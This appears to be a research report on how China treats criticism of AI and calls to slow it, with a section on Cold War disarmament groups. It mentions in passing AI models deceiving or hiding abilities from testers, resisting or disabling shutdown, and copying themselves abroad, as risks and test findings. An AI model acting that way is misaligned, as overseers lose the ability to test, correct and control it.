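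The sceptics' best evidence is what the state makes companies do. TC260, the committee that wrote about models deceiving their testers, also drafted the standard that requires chatbots to respect "core socialist values". Under that standard, a developer that checks its training data by hand must sample at least 4,000 items from each collection, and at least 96 per cent must comply with the content rules. The committee has only warned and advised developers about models that hide their abilities from testers.

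Colville checked the results in three Chinese chatbots by asking them in English for exchange programmes that preserve Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek only praised the government's efforts to protect ethnic cultures, while Alibaba's suggested some programmes but also promoted the government's work. The model from Zhipu, which regularly sends representatives to international meetings on AI safety, also denied that Taiwan had ever had a "democratization process". Such answers make a chatbot safer under the standard's definition.

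Some of the same people, as well as the same committee, work on both kinds of safety. Colville notes that two scientists who contributed to the content standard had also written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Matt Sheehan, another Carnegie researcher. Version 3.0 of the framework also mixes the two kinds, listing risks that include illegal output, deceptive models, biased algorithms and foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips. A company's safety team may have to deal with all of these, and a short-staffed manager will probably start with the tests a product must pass to launch.

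Serious work on loss of control is possible in China even if, as Ryan and colleagues argue, AI safety there serves only the state. An AI system that disabled its own shutdown script would threaten the state as well as individuals, so a government concerned only with its own survival would still have a reason to support research on preventing it.

It is less certain how much the leadership will sacrifice to prevent a catastrophe. The content rules show that it will burden Chinese companies when it considers a danger serious, but it has not yet burdened them comparably over loss of control. One innocent explanation is that political answers are easy to check, while nobody has a reliable way to test a model that knows it is being tested. Another is that officials thought the danger remote. Before the incidents of summer 2026, the think tank that tested coding models published a report that ranked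 loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Version 3.0 suggests that official thinking has since changed. Binding limits on a leading Chinese company's model because it had deceived its testers would be much stronger evidence of the leadership's willingness to make sacrifices than another framework.

The official phrase "human control" does not specify which humans should have control or who may remove them. A surveillance system that obeyed every police order would be under human control. Colville points out that some Western researchers count AI that strengthens authoritarian rule among the catastrophic risks. A Chinese scientist can warn that people may lose control of AI, but would find it much harder to warn in public about what the state may do with AI it controls.

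## Surveillance and labour: AI criticism that is blocked or aimed at companies

Lao Dongyan, the Tsinghua University law professor, published an early warning of that kind in 2019 without any visible penalty. She continued to give them, and in 2024 censors removed her criticism of the national internet identity. Her experience gives some idea of where the limit lies and how it has moved.

### Facial recognition in the Beijing subway

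In October 2019, news reports said the Beijing subway would use facial recognition to screen passengers at security checks so that crowds could move faster. Lao (2019) called the plan crazy in *The hidden worries of facial recognition technology*.

Her objections were mostly legal. Companies already needed a person's consent to collect a phone number or an address, but nobody had set comparable limits on collecting facial data, which identifies people more directly. She argued that a government body should need explicit legal authority to collect it. The subway had held a hearing before it changed its fares, and she asked whether a person's face mattered less than a few yuan. She also asked who would write the criteria for sorting passengers, whether the public could read them, and what a wrongly classified passenger could do about it. Officials had offered no solid evidence that the scanners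 would save time, and she argued that saving time would not justify them anyway, since by that standard the subway should have no security checks at all.

Lao also explained why she feared the state more than companies. At a lecture on facial recognition, a woman who worked in the media had deleted the feature from her payment apps on the spot. The woman did not mind the police having her data but was afraid that companies would abuse it. Lao thought a company that misused her data could cost her some money, but if public authorities misused it, she could not tell what she and her family might lose, which could include their property, jobs, freedom or lives. She added that the government could get hold of any data a company held. If so, limits on companies protect people from the state only to the extent that they reduce the data companies collect.

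The essay ended by asking the national legislature's standing committee to review whether the subway's plan was lawful. This was an official channel, and a commentary on a state-run news site had already criticised the spread of facial recognition. Lao kept her university post, spoke at seminars and wrote columns for Chinese media. In 2020 she objected again when the managers of her housing compound planned to put face scanners at the gate. Local officials met her, and residents kept the option of using a card or a phone.

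### From the health code to the internet identity

Lao next criticised measures closer to national policy. In May 2022, Beijing linked public transport tickets to the health code, a phone app that people had to show in public places under Xi Jinping's zero-COVID policy. Officials promised to use the data only to control disease. Lao wrote, "I'm human, not a zoo animal," and argued that a promise was not enough without a law, because people whose data leaked would have no way to seek redress.

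Censors deleted that post on a Monday, according to Radio Free Asia's *Chinese censors delete post hitting out at mass, high-tech pandemic surveillance*, but she published two more that Wednesday. In them she asked for legal limits on software that recognises faces, voices and emotions, and tagged the accounts of China's highest court and chief prosecutor.

In September, a month before a Party congress, every post disappeared from Lao's Weibo account, which by then had more than 400,000 followers. Stella Chen reported in *Another China policy critic vanishes from social media ahead of party congress* that the cause was unclear and that Lao would not comment. Censors may have deleted the posts, or Lao may have done it herself under pressure or out of caution.

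Lao was back on Weibo with 800,000 followers by the summer of 2024, when the government published its draft rules for the internet identity. She compared the plan to the health code and warned that it could let the state monitor what people did online and turn internet access into "a privilege that requires permission to enjoy". According to Biometric Update's *China censors online criticism of digital ID plan*, pro-government users attacked her, the post disappeared, and Weibo muted her account for 90 days. Wang adds that state media attacked her too. Censors also deleted other people's popular posts against the plan, so they were not reacting only to Lao's reputation.

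Officials tolerated Lao's 2019 essay but not her 2024 post, and tone cannot explain the difference, because the essay was at least as harsh about the state. The essay was aimed at a city's subway, while the internet identity she criticised in the post came from the police ministry and the national internet regulator. By 2024 Lao also had a much larger audience, and her comparison with the health code recalled restrictions that had led to street protests in 2022. The Party's leaders were gathering for their summer meeting at Beidaihe, a politically sensitive time. Any of these differences might have been enough to change the officials' response.

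Platforms seldom have to give a reason for deleting an article. China's 2020 rules on online content do not require them to notify the writer or hear an objection, according to *中國數字時代 404 文庫 2026 年 9 月收錄的被刪文章* (2026), a guide to one month's deleted articles. A draft revision of a separate regulation would require platforms to accept user appeals, but the government had not published a final version by early November 2026.

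The internet identity scheme took effect on 15 July 2025. To get an internet identity, a user scans their national identity card and face into an app that the Ministry of Public Security developed. The scheme is officially voluntary, although more than 80 apps began testing it within days of the draft's release. Lao predicted that it would become compulsory, which has not yet happened, but the rules encourage public and private services to adopt it.

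At Shanghai's Halloween celebrations in 2023, police questioned a man dressed as a surveillance camera, and nobody outside the authorities learned what happened to him. Wang treats this as suppression of protest against surveillance. It may have been, but police also broke up crowds and arrested people in other satirical costumes. The next year the city confined Halloween to designated places, which suggests that the crowds worried officials at least as much as the surveillance costume did.

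### A lawsuit against a wildlife park

Three days before Lao published her subway essay, the legal academic Guo Bing sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou over its use of facial recognition. He had paid 1,360 yuan for an annual pass that admitted him and his wife by fingerprint. In October 2019 the park told pass holders they would have to register their faces to get in. Guo refused and asked for his money back.

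In November 2020 a district court found that the park had broken its contract with him and ordered it to pay him 1,038 yuan, about US$160, and delete his facial data. The following April an appeal court ordered the park to delete his fingerprint data too. Neither court declared the park's notices invalid, as he had asked, so the rulings did not directly help other visitors.

Chinese media covered the lawsuit widely as the country's first over facial recognition, and judges and lawmakers soon went further than Guo's case required. In July 2021 the Supreme People's Court told lower courts when to hold businesses liable for scanning faces, and said that managers of housing compounds must offer residents another way to enter. A national law on personal information followed that November. The government had been drafting that law anyway, so it was not entirely the result of Guo's lawsuit. But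 he could make his argument in court and in the press for a year and a half without any official having to defend the state's actions.

### What the facial recognition rules require

The Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security issued detailed rules on facial recognition that took effect on 1 June 2025 and would have settled Guo's dispute. A business must have a specific purpose and a real need to scan faces. If it relies on people's consent, it must ask for it separately and let them withdraw it. If another method would serve the same purpose, the business cannot make a face scan the only way to prove identity. It must normally keep the data on the scanning device, and it may not put scanners in hotel rooms, toilets or changing rooms.

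An organisation that holds facial data on at least 100,000 people must also file with the regulator. Biometric Update's *China toughens rules on private FRT while consolidating Beijing's digital rule* reports that 69 organisations in Beijing had begun filing, and that officials described the rules as a response to public complaints. The regulator is targeting sectors including transport, education, sport and retail.

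The police face looser limits, although the rules do not list them as exempt. State bodies can process personal data without consent when they need it to carry out their legal duties. The requirement to offer an alternative does not apply where the state has set other rules for checking identity. Facial recognition cameras in public places must be necessary for public security and have a visible sign beside them, but the ministry that helped write this condition also runs the police. Although shoppers can now ask a supermarket why it needs their faces, subway passengers still have no comparable way to get the criteria that the police use.

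The rules also encourage organisations that verify people by face to use state channels, including the national internet identity, so that they need to store less facial data themselves. This may well reduce leaks and fraud by companies. But criticism of companies, which officials welcomed, thereby helped to justify the system that Lao was punished for criticising. State storage does not guarantee safety either. Biometric Update cites a *Wired* investigation that found evidence that government employees were selling personal information on the black market. Lao had warned in 2019 that the people in charge of such data would have selfish desires and weaknesses like anybody else.

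### Delivery algorithms and the man who organised riders

Critics of workplace AI have also met with both success and punishment. In September 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation into the software that sets deadlines for food delivery riders, titled (in translation) "Delivery riders, trapped in the system". It described a vicious circle in which riders sped and ran red lights to avoid fines for lateness, the software recorded shorter journey times, and the companies shortened the deadlines again. According to the magazine, the longest time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery fell from an hour in 2016 to 38 minutes in 2018.

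The two main platforms responded almost immediately. Ele.me said it would let customers choose to wait five or ten minutes longer, which many readers saw as an attempt to shift responsibility to customers. Meituan promised riders eight minutes of flexibility. In July 2021, seven government agencies told platforms not to judge riders by the "strictest algorithm", to relax deadlines and to pay at least the local minimum wage. Since March 2022, national rules on recommendation algorithms have also required platforms to protect workers' pay and rest when software assigns their orders.

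The magazine's article probably helped bring this about, since the agencies addressed the problem it had described. But the government was also in the middle of a wide campaign to bring large internet companies under control, and might have acted on delivery work anyway.

Chen Guojiang, a delivery rider in Beijing, ran a mutual-aid network of rider chat groups with more than 14,000 members. He gave advice on accidents and unpaid wages and posted videos about working conditions. In February 2021 he publicised riders' complaints that the delivery company Ele.me had made a promised holiday bonus almost impossible to earn. The company apologised. Later that month police detained Chen for "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", an offence that can bring five years in prison, and held him for months.

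Chen and the magazine criticised the same industry within six months of each other, and the company conceded his latest complaint, so the subject can hardly explain why they were treated differently. Unlike the magazine, Chen could contact thousands of riders directly. The charge is too vague to show whether the police objected to the chat groups, the videos or the prospect of a strike. Still, his detention fits what King and colleagues found about collective action.

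### Losing a job to AI

In 2026 a Chinese court ruled that a company broke the law by dismissing a man on the grounds that AI had taken over his job. Wang reports that people widely discussed the case as an example of balancing innovation with protecting workers. She writes that people in China can publicly debate job losses and AI scams, especially when they present these as matters of responsible governance.

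The ruling suits the government. A court applied existing law to one employer, and nobody questioned the national policy of spreading AI through the economy. The remedy also went to a single worker, after the fact, and the judgment gives employees no say over whether a company replaces them.

A writer who estimated AI job losses nationwide would take a greater risk than one who described a single dismissed worker. In June 2023, Weibo blocked three prominent users for offences that included "hyping up the unemployment rate". One of them was evidently Wu Xiaobo, a business journalist with more than 4.7 million followers who had compared China's economic problems to the Great Depression, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China censors prominent journalist who raised concerns about economy* (2023). Wu was not writing about AI or organising anybody, but a credible estimate of the jobs lost to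 AI would, like the unemployment rate, reflect on the government rather than on one employer.

Some people in China may be silent about AI and jobs because they are content. Wang cites a KPMG survey in which 69 per cent of Chinese respondents, but only 35 per cent of Americans, said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks. She warns against taking such answers at face value in a country that censors arguments to the contrary. Her warning is fair, but censorship may not explain the whole gap, since cheap and useful products would also make people view AI favourably.

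### Essays about AI that disappeared

According to Wang, censors have removed a call for the government to allow foreign AI tools, a question about whether China was becoming an "AI island" cut off from the rest of the world, and a warning that heavy use of AI in creative industries would lower the quality of the work. She gives no titles, authors or dates, so it is difficult to judge whether the censors objected to the arguments about AI or to something else in the texts.

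The first two would cause trouble for a fairly obvious reason. Chinese users generally need software that evades the state's internet filters to reach the best-known foreign chatbots, so a call for access is also a criticism of the filters. Officials seem to be enforcing the filters more strictly. China Digital Times' *【CDT周报】第292期* (2026) examined government and institutional tender documents for systems to detect such software. The buyers wanted to identify each user by real name, build a profile, see through encryption and keep evidence for punishment. The site, which archives censored Chinese writing, concluded that enforcement was moving from blocking connections towards catching the people who make them.

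The deletion of the essay on creative work is more puzzling. In April 2026 WeChat banned automated publishing because it was displacing human writers, and the Chinese financial news service Yicai covered the decision openly. Zheng (2026), in *WeChat Bans AI-Generated Posts as Human Content Creators Get Pushed Aside*, quotes a company representative saying that the platform had always encouraged genuine human creation. The essayist may have blamed government policy, whereas WeChat blamed users who automated their accounts. A nervous moderator may also have made a mistake.

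Archives of deleted articles usually can't settle such questions. China Digital Times had preserved 2,785 articles by the end of November 2026. Its archive records that a link has stopped working, but not who removed the article or under which rule. In a few cases, the author may have removed it under pressure. The archive is also far from complete. In September 2026 it added 31 articles, 29 of them from WeChat, but many more disappeared from the Chinese internet.

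Writers and translators also remove material themselves. China Digital Times' *【404维修站】从“中国间谍”到“竞争对手剑蝶* (November 2026) compared a *New York Times* opinion piece about Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, with a Chinese translation and found the translation mostly faithful. But the translation left out a passage about the alleged smuggling of US$7 billion worth of Nvidia equipment into China, and it changed "Chinese spies" to a competitor's "sword butterflies", which in Chinese sounds like the word for spies. Readers could still follow most of the argument about AI chips. Such wordplay may not work for much longer because, as Wang points out, AI helps platforms recognise coded language.

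China's content rules for chatbots can also restrict writing before publication, because they may limit a Chinese chatbot's answers when a writer asks for help drafting an essay on surveillance.

### Target, form and topic

The main Chinese cases suggest that the target of a criticism and the form it takes matter more than its topic.

| Case | Target | Form | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo Bing, 2019–2021 | A wildlife park | Lawsuit | Partial victory |
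| Delivery investigation, 2020 | Two companies | Magazine article | New rules for platforms |
| Chen Guojiang, 2021 | Delivery companies | Network of riders | Detention |
| Lao on the subway, 2019 | A city transport service | Essay | No visible penalty |
| Lao on the health code, 2022 | A city carrying out national policy | Social media posts | One post deleted |
| Lao on the internet identity, 2024 | Two national agencies | Social media post | Deletion and a 90-day mute |

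Guo and Lao both objected to the collection of facial data without giving people a proper choice, and the outcome depended largely on who was collecting it. The magazine and Chen both criticised delivery platforms, but only Chen had organised the riders. However, these are famous cases, not a random sample. Many lesser-known complaints about companies probably failed, and some criticism of the police may have survived because few people read it.

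Officials tolerate criticism of companies and sometimes protect it. KrASIA's *Regulators punish Weibo for cutting info about Alibaba exec's scandal* reports that in 2020 the internet regulator ordered that Weibo be punished for interfering with online discussion of a scandal widely understood to involve an Alibaba executive. Alibaba was one of Weibo's largest shareholders, and the regulator was evidently unwilling to let a company use censorship for its own purposes.

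Loyalty also gives a critic of central policy little protection. Hu Xijin, a nationalist commentator and former editor of a state newspaper, fell silent on social media in the summer of 2024 after he published an essay on the Third Plenum, the Party meeting that also called for oversight of AI. He had stressed the importance of private business, and analysts concluded that officials had punished him for departing from the Party's line, according to Global Voices' *China's top nationalist influencer Hu Xijin silenced for over a month* (2024). An AI scientist who offered an independent reading of a Party document on AI could face the same trouble, even if they generally supported the government.

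Some cases fit this pattern less well, such as a dispute at a car lamp factory in Changzhou. There, 107 new employees resisted together when the company told them to resign with half a month's pay or move to lower-paid work, and the company apologised and improved its offer. Censors still deleted two articles about the dispute, one of which advised workers to learn English so that they could speak to the world. Collective action can therefore succeed inside one workplace even when censors delete articles that might spread the example or take it abroad.

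A private complaint about an employer can also be dangerous for the person who makes it. *【404文库】中国数字时代2026年11月404文章统计* (2026) records 39 deleted articles that China Digital Times collected in November 2026, some of them about Jing Shuren, who received a criminal sentence after demanding unpaid wages.

Wu's suspension is a stronger exception, because he neither organised people nor attacked a particular policy. It suggests that some topics, such as mass unemployment, are sensitive because they reflect on the country as a whole. The deleted essay on creative work could be another exception. Whom a criticism of AI targets and what form it takes are still the best guide to how officials will treat it, but someone who named no official and gathered no crowd could still lose an account.

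### Russia, Vietnam and the Gulf

A Russian lawsuit closely parallels Guo's. In 2019 the activist Alyona Popova sued the Moscow authorities over the facial recognition cameras they had installed in the city. A court dismissed her case that November, about a week after Guo filed his. Both cases were about facial recognition, but Popova sued a government and Guo sued a wildlife park. Two lawsuits in different legal systems are weak evidence, although the result fits the pattern in China.

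Vietnam's prosecutions of energy researchers show that expert criticism of state plans and important industries can be dangerous there. None of those prosecutions concerned AI, so it is unclear whether the authorities would treat someone who audited a police algorithm the same way.

In the Gulf monarchies, the reported disputes are about the use of AI for censorship. The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 7* relays reports that OpenAI was discussing a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates that would follow local political restrictions. According to AP's *AI Chatbots at Risk of Spreading Government Restrictions on Speech* (2026), a study by Meta's Oversight Board found that Anthropic's chatbot Claude would write a pamphlet critical of Donald Trump or King Charles III but declined to write one about Saudi Arabia's crown prince. Neither source covers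 what would happen to a Saudi or an Emirati who publicly criticised their government's use of AI.

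## Calls to slow AI development

A Chinese engineer could write an essay calling for slower AI development without naming any official or gathering a crowd. The essay could start from a danger that Xi Jinping has described, that people might lose control of AI, but its conclusion would contradict the national policy of speeding AI into every part of the economy. The response to such calls is therefore a good test of whether advocates who repeat an official warning may also propose a remedy the government has not endorsed.

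### The American proposal and the Chinese reply

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay urging developers to slow the advance of frontier AI to gain more time to manage the risks. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, endorsed it. According to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Amodei wanted a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" that would "require cooperation with China".

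Amodei also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to ..." and wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

The combination was hard for China to accept. Suppose American models are eight months ahead of Chinese ones. If every developer stops for a year, the Americans are still eight months ahead when work resumes. If everyone slows down while China loses access to chips, the gap will probably widen. A Chinese official could fear runaway AI and still refuse those terms. Amodei had the opposite worry, and told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down too.

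The Chinese foreign ministry replied on 14 September. In Xinhua's official English version, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance. Foreign commentators took this as dismissing warnings about AI.

Guo's original Chinese is more ambiguous. He objected to "spreading all kinds of threat narratives" (散播各种威胁叙事), which could refer to warnings that AI threatens humanity or to claims that Chinese AI threatens the United States. According to Xinhua's Chinese report, the reporter had asked about both the slowdown and the supposed Chinese threat. State television's summary, which Yicai republished, mentioned only the American claims of a Chinese threat. Guo did not say in any of these versions whether AI should develop more slowly.

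The state-backed newspaper Global Times was blunter, calling Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding back Chinese AI in an editorial quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The newspaper also argued that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control", so it accepted that loss of control is a danger and used it as an argument against his plan. A separate Global Times article, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), attributed the proposals to Anthropic's business interests.

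President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown too. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said that week, and before he met Xi on 24 September he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Democratic governments can also prioritize winning the AI race. But Amodei, Altman and Musk could oppose the president's policy in public, and some American lawmakers responded to similar warnings by calling for new rules.

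### Chen Yixin's six risks

The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published one of his own in a magazine run by the internet regulator. It was probably not a reply, since a minister's signed essay usually takes longer than a day to prepare. The financial website JRJ republished his list of six risks:

1. Hostile forces use fake videos and automated accounts to spread rumours and threaten the political system.
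2. AI helps attackers find flaws in software. Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.
3. Foreign spies use AI to gather secrets, and Chinese users leak data by entering it into foreign products.
4. Some countries use trade restrictions and closed models to monopolise the technology.
5. Opaque algorithms, bias and misuse of personal data unsettle society, and it is hard to say who is responsible for an automated decision.
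6. AI is changing how armies fight.

The six risks do not include loss of control. The fifth includes several complaints that an accountability advocate might make, but Chen treated them as problems for the state to manage and did not suggest that citizens should be able to challenge the state's own systems.

Chen's remedies included stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor risks, new laws, and more research into chips and software, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He did not propose slowing AI development, and in Cowhig's English translation (2026) he describes innovation as "the primary driving force" and security as "the baseline requirement".

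In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Lee (2026) considers the essay the clearest evidence that Chinese and American officials are arguing about different things. Americans weigh safety against speed, and ask how fast models should improve while people are still learning to test and secure them. In China, the main tension is between control and speed. Control means the Party's command of information, data and social order, and speed depends heavily on how quickly people and businesses adopt AI. The state security ministry and the internet regulator mostly represent control, while the national planning commission and the industry ministry represent speed. Lee also lists stronger Party leadership and tighter management of online information among Chen's remedies.

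A pause in frontier development would help neither camp much. Existing models can already produce a convincing fake video of a leader, so stopping work on the next model would not remove Chen's first risk. The industrial officials have a target of raising adoption of AI agents and smart devices above 90 per cent by 2030. They could pursue much of that with existing models, but a pause would make it harder for China to catch up with the United States.

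The two camps overlap, as Lee acknowledges. The industry ministry helped issue the rules on labelling AI content, and the internet regulator supervises the committee that has written about models resisting shutdown. Their relative influence may change. Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that the balance between control and growth has shifted with how strong China believes its technology and economy are. If they are right, a leadership that believes it is behind will be especially hard to persuade to slow down.

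### What people in China have said

On 17 September a reporter asked Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the technology company Huawei, about the American calls to slow AI development. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) quotes Reuters' English version of his answer, in which he said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could "also feel the risks". In the Chinese version, which is firmer, he said they "need to speed up" (需要加快步伐) and then perhaps they would feel the same as the leading American companies. He added that developers had to balance progress against managing risk.

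Chinese readers could easily find these remarks. 中财网's *华为徐直军：中国AI尚未感知前沿风险 需加速追赶* (2026) reported them the same day, and Huawei itself published the exchange on 5 October, according to IT之家's *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发* (2026).

Xu's argument is a weak basis for safety policy. If developers notice a danger only once their models are powerful enough to cause it, it is risky to speed up until they notice. Developers already had some evidence of such dangers from Kimi K3's behaviour in British tests. Xu also had a commercial reason to favour faster development, because Huawei sells equipment that AI developers use.

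Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, rarely gives interviews. Thorbecke notes that he co-wrote a recent company paper with a warning that the behaviour of AI agents is "untrustworthy". The warning is technical, not an opinion on how quickly anyone should build agents, and Liang may not have chosen the word himself.

One of his researchers, Liu Shengyu, wrote about the race in a personal blog post on 13 September, which Zhang (2026) translates in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu specialises in kernels, the low-level code that makes AI run efficiently on chips, and expected AI to match his work within a year. He had considered working less, or even obstructing the training of new models, but concluded that other companies' models would end his career anyway. He felt he had no choice but to join "the cruel arms race". He also compared the prospect of Anthropic controlling the most advanced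 AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

Liu cut one passage short because he feared censors would block it, but that passage was about a future communist society, not AI escaping control. Five days later, the post was still online, and several Chinese outlets, including state-owned Yicai, had covered it sympathetically.

Some Chinese scientists have supported much stronger restraint by signing the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The ban would apply to every country and includes no chip controls, so a Chinese scientist could sign without endorsing American trade policy. Signing a statement on an American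 website still challenges the Chinese government much less than arguing in a Chinese newspaper that China's own laboratories should stop.

A more limited pause is already somewhat accepted in China. Under the framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a developer should suspend a model that crosses a red line. An advocate who cites the framework can ask a company to stop because its model failed a test, without claiming that national policy is moving too fast. Outside testing may be similarly acceptable, although The Straits Times notes that China has not proposed the independent monitors inside AI companies that Anthropic wanted.

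### Why few people call for a slowdown

Censorship and fear are one possible explanation. Wang describes Chinese technology founders who have learned to leave the largest questions about AI to the state. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, disappeared from public view after criticising financial regulators, and the authorities barred executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while investigating its sale to Meta. A founder who privately wanted slower AI development would have good reason to keep quiet.

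However, censors did not hide the American proposal. Xinhua described it in Chinese, and IT之家 reported that Altman and Musk supported it. These reports appeared alongside criticism of the idea, so they do not show what would happen to a Chinese writer who agreed with Amodei.

IT之家 also repeated a claim by Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, that nobody in China talks about AI doom. The claim is false, because Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi have both warned about human extinction. But a worried reader who believed it might feel more alone and so be less likely to speak up.

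A second explanation is that people in China sincerely believe a slowdown would serve American interests. Liu's post supports this, and Zhang found that readers' comments overwhelmingly agreed with him, though comments on censored websites are a poor sample of opinion. She also describes talking at a conference in Seoul with a Chinese attendee who had worked around AI for years. When she explained that Amodei wanted democracies to stay ahead because he believed in democracy, the man was baffled and asked whether that was all. He was only one person, but he was speaking privately and outside China, so his disbelief was probably genuine.

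Sincere distrust can still depend on official policy. Chan points out that Chinese talk of a Western "low-carbon conspiracy" stopped after 2011, when the government made clean technology central to its five-year plan. Commentators may have changed their minds once China stood to gain from cutting emissions, or censors may have suppressed the theory.

People in China may also worry less about AI. The KPMG survey that Wang cites found much more optimism there than in the United States. The New York Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that officials in Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and arresting those responsible. Confidence in that power would make a slowdown seem unnecessary, but that confidence would be misplaced if a model had already copied itself abroad.

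Low public concern helps explain the lack of a popular movement, but it explains the official position less well. Officials have warned about loss of control, and jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan said November's article in *Qiushi* contained the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Meanwhile, the Chinese developer Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training".

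Distrust best explains the hostility to Amodei's plan, because his chip controls gave people in China a concrete reason for distrust. It is less convincing as an explanation for why China has no prominent campaign for a slowdown on equal terms. Fear of contradicting national policy probably matters more there. The Chinese government's refusal may need neither explanation, since Trump also refused and had no reason to suspect a plot to help America.

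### How to separate the explanations

Researchers could test the three explanations, which predict different results, by adapting the method that King and colleagues used to study Chinese censorship. They would submit similar posts warning that AI might escape human control. Some would recommend more testing and others slower development, and each would attribute the idea to either an American executive or a Chinese scientist.

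| Explanation | Posts calling for a slowdown | Readers' response |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship | Censors delete more of them than of posts calling for testing, whoever proposed the idea | Few people see them |
| Distrust of the United States | Most stay online | Readers attack the American proposal but are open to the Chinese one |
| Less worry about AI | Most stay online | Readers show little interest in either |

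More than one explanation could be true, and the experiment would miss people who were too afraid to write or reply. It could also endanger anyone in China who helped run it.

An anonymous survey could reach some of the silent people through a list experiment, which hides each person's answer. Half the respondents see three harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same three plus a fourth, "China should slow the development of its most powerful AI models." If the first group agrees with 1.2 statements on average and the second with 1.6, about 40 per cent of people agree with the fourth. If only 10 per cent said so when asked directly, many supporters were probably hiding their opinion. If the list experiment also showed about 10 per cent support, fear would be a poor explanation for the silence. Researchers could then test whether support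 rose when the proposal bound American companies equally and left out chip controls.

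## Soviet members in Cold War disarmament groups

Any campaign to slow AI in both China and the United States would need members in both countries, and only the Americans could safely criticise their own government. Campaigners against nuclear weapons faced the same problem during the Cold War. Western members could criticise their governments' missiles in the newspapers, but the Soviet one-party state punished such criticism. Two international groups accepted Soviet members despite this restriction, and a third group, in Moscow, tried to work without official approval.

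### Doctors who spoke only about nuclear war

In 1961, Bernard Lown, an American cardiologist, founded Physicians for Social Responsibility with eight other doctors. In 1979 he wrote to Yevgeny Chazov, a Soviet cardiologist he had known for years. Chazov was then the personal physician of the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, according to Synapse (2018), a student newspaper. Three American and three Soviet doctors met in Geneva in December 1980 and laid the foundations of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), according to IPPNW's *Founding*.

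The doctors spoke only about nuclear war. They described its effects on people and the climate, and asked both superpowers to stop testing nuclear weapons and promise not to use them first. This kept Soviet members out of trouble, but it was not quite neutral. Leonid Brezhnev renounced the first use of nuclear weapons in 1982 and Mikhail Gorbachev suspended Soviet tests in 1985, while the United States did neither. By then Soviet members could repeat the group's main demands without opposing their government, which American members could not do.

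In return, the group gained unusual access. Soviet television broadcast an hour-long discussion between American and Soviet doctors in 1982, and Lown and Chazov met Gorbachev in December 1985. The Nobel Prize website's profile, *International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War*, counts 135,000 members by 1985, including 60,000 in the Soviet Union and 28,000 in the United States. The Soviet figure is better evidence of official approval than of members' enthusiasm, since joining was safe and employers may have encouraged it. There is also little evidence of what Chazov told his powerful patients about the arms race, or whether they listened.

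### The dispute over the 1985 Nobel Prize

IPPNW won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 1985. The Norwegian Nobel Committee's *Press release* (1985) attached "particular importance" to the fact that Soviet and American doctors had founded the group together.

Attention soon turned to a letter Chazov had signed in 1973 with other Soviet scientists, which called Andrei Sakharov a "tool for enemy propaganda". Sakharov, a physicist who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, had become the country's best-known defender of human rights. He had won the peace prize himself in 1975, but the government would not let him travel to Oslo to collect it. In 1985 he was living under police guard in the closed city of Gorky.

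West German Chancellor Helmut Kohl and nine other Christian Democratic leaders asked the committee not to give Chazov the prize. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kohl Joins Nobel Protest*, they said the letter had led to Sakharov's exile. They exaggerated, because the exile came seven years later, after Sakharov condemned the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. But Chazov had lent his reputation as a doctor to a public campaign against a man who could not reply in the Soviet press.

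Journalists were pressing Chazov about the letter at a news conference in Oslo when a Soviet television reporter had a heart attack. According to TIME, Lown and Chazov helped revive him. Chazov then told the journalists that they had just seen how well Soviets and Americans could work together to defeat death.

Lown answered the wider criticism in his acceptance speech, which IPPNW's *Nobel Peace Prizes* quotes. He said that doctors were "not indifferent to other human rights", but that survival came first because every other right depended on it.

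The fact that people must be alive to enjoy free speech does not show that saying nothing about Sakharov made nuclear war less likely. Lown also needed to claim that the Soviet authorities would have withdrawn their doctors if the group had defended him, which they might well have done. The group's silence also had a drawback, since the Soviet government gained prestige from the group's Nobel Peace Prize. The Los Angeles Times' *Nobel peace Prize Won by Anti-War Physicians* reports that the official Soviet news agency announced the award promptly, although in 1975 Soviet media had called Sakharov's prize a reward for "anti-Sovietism".

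### Pugwash and the private route to Soviet leaders

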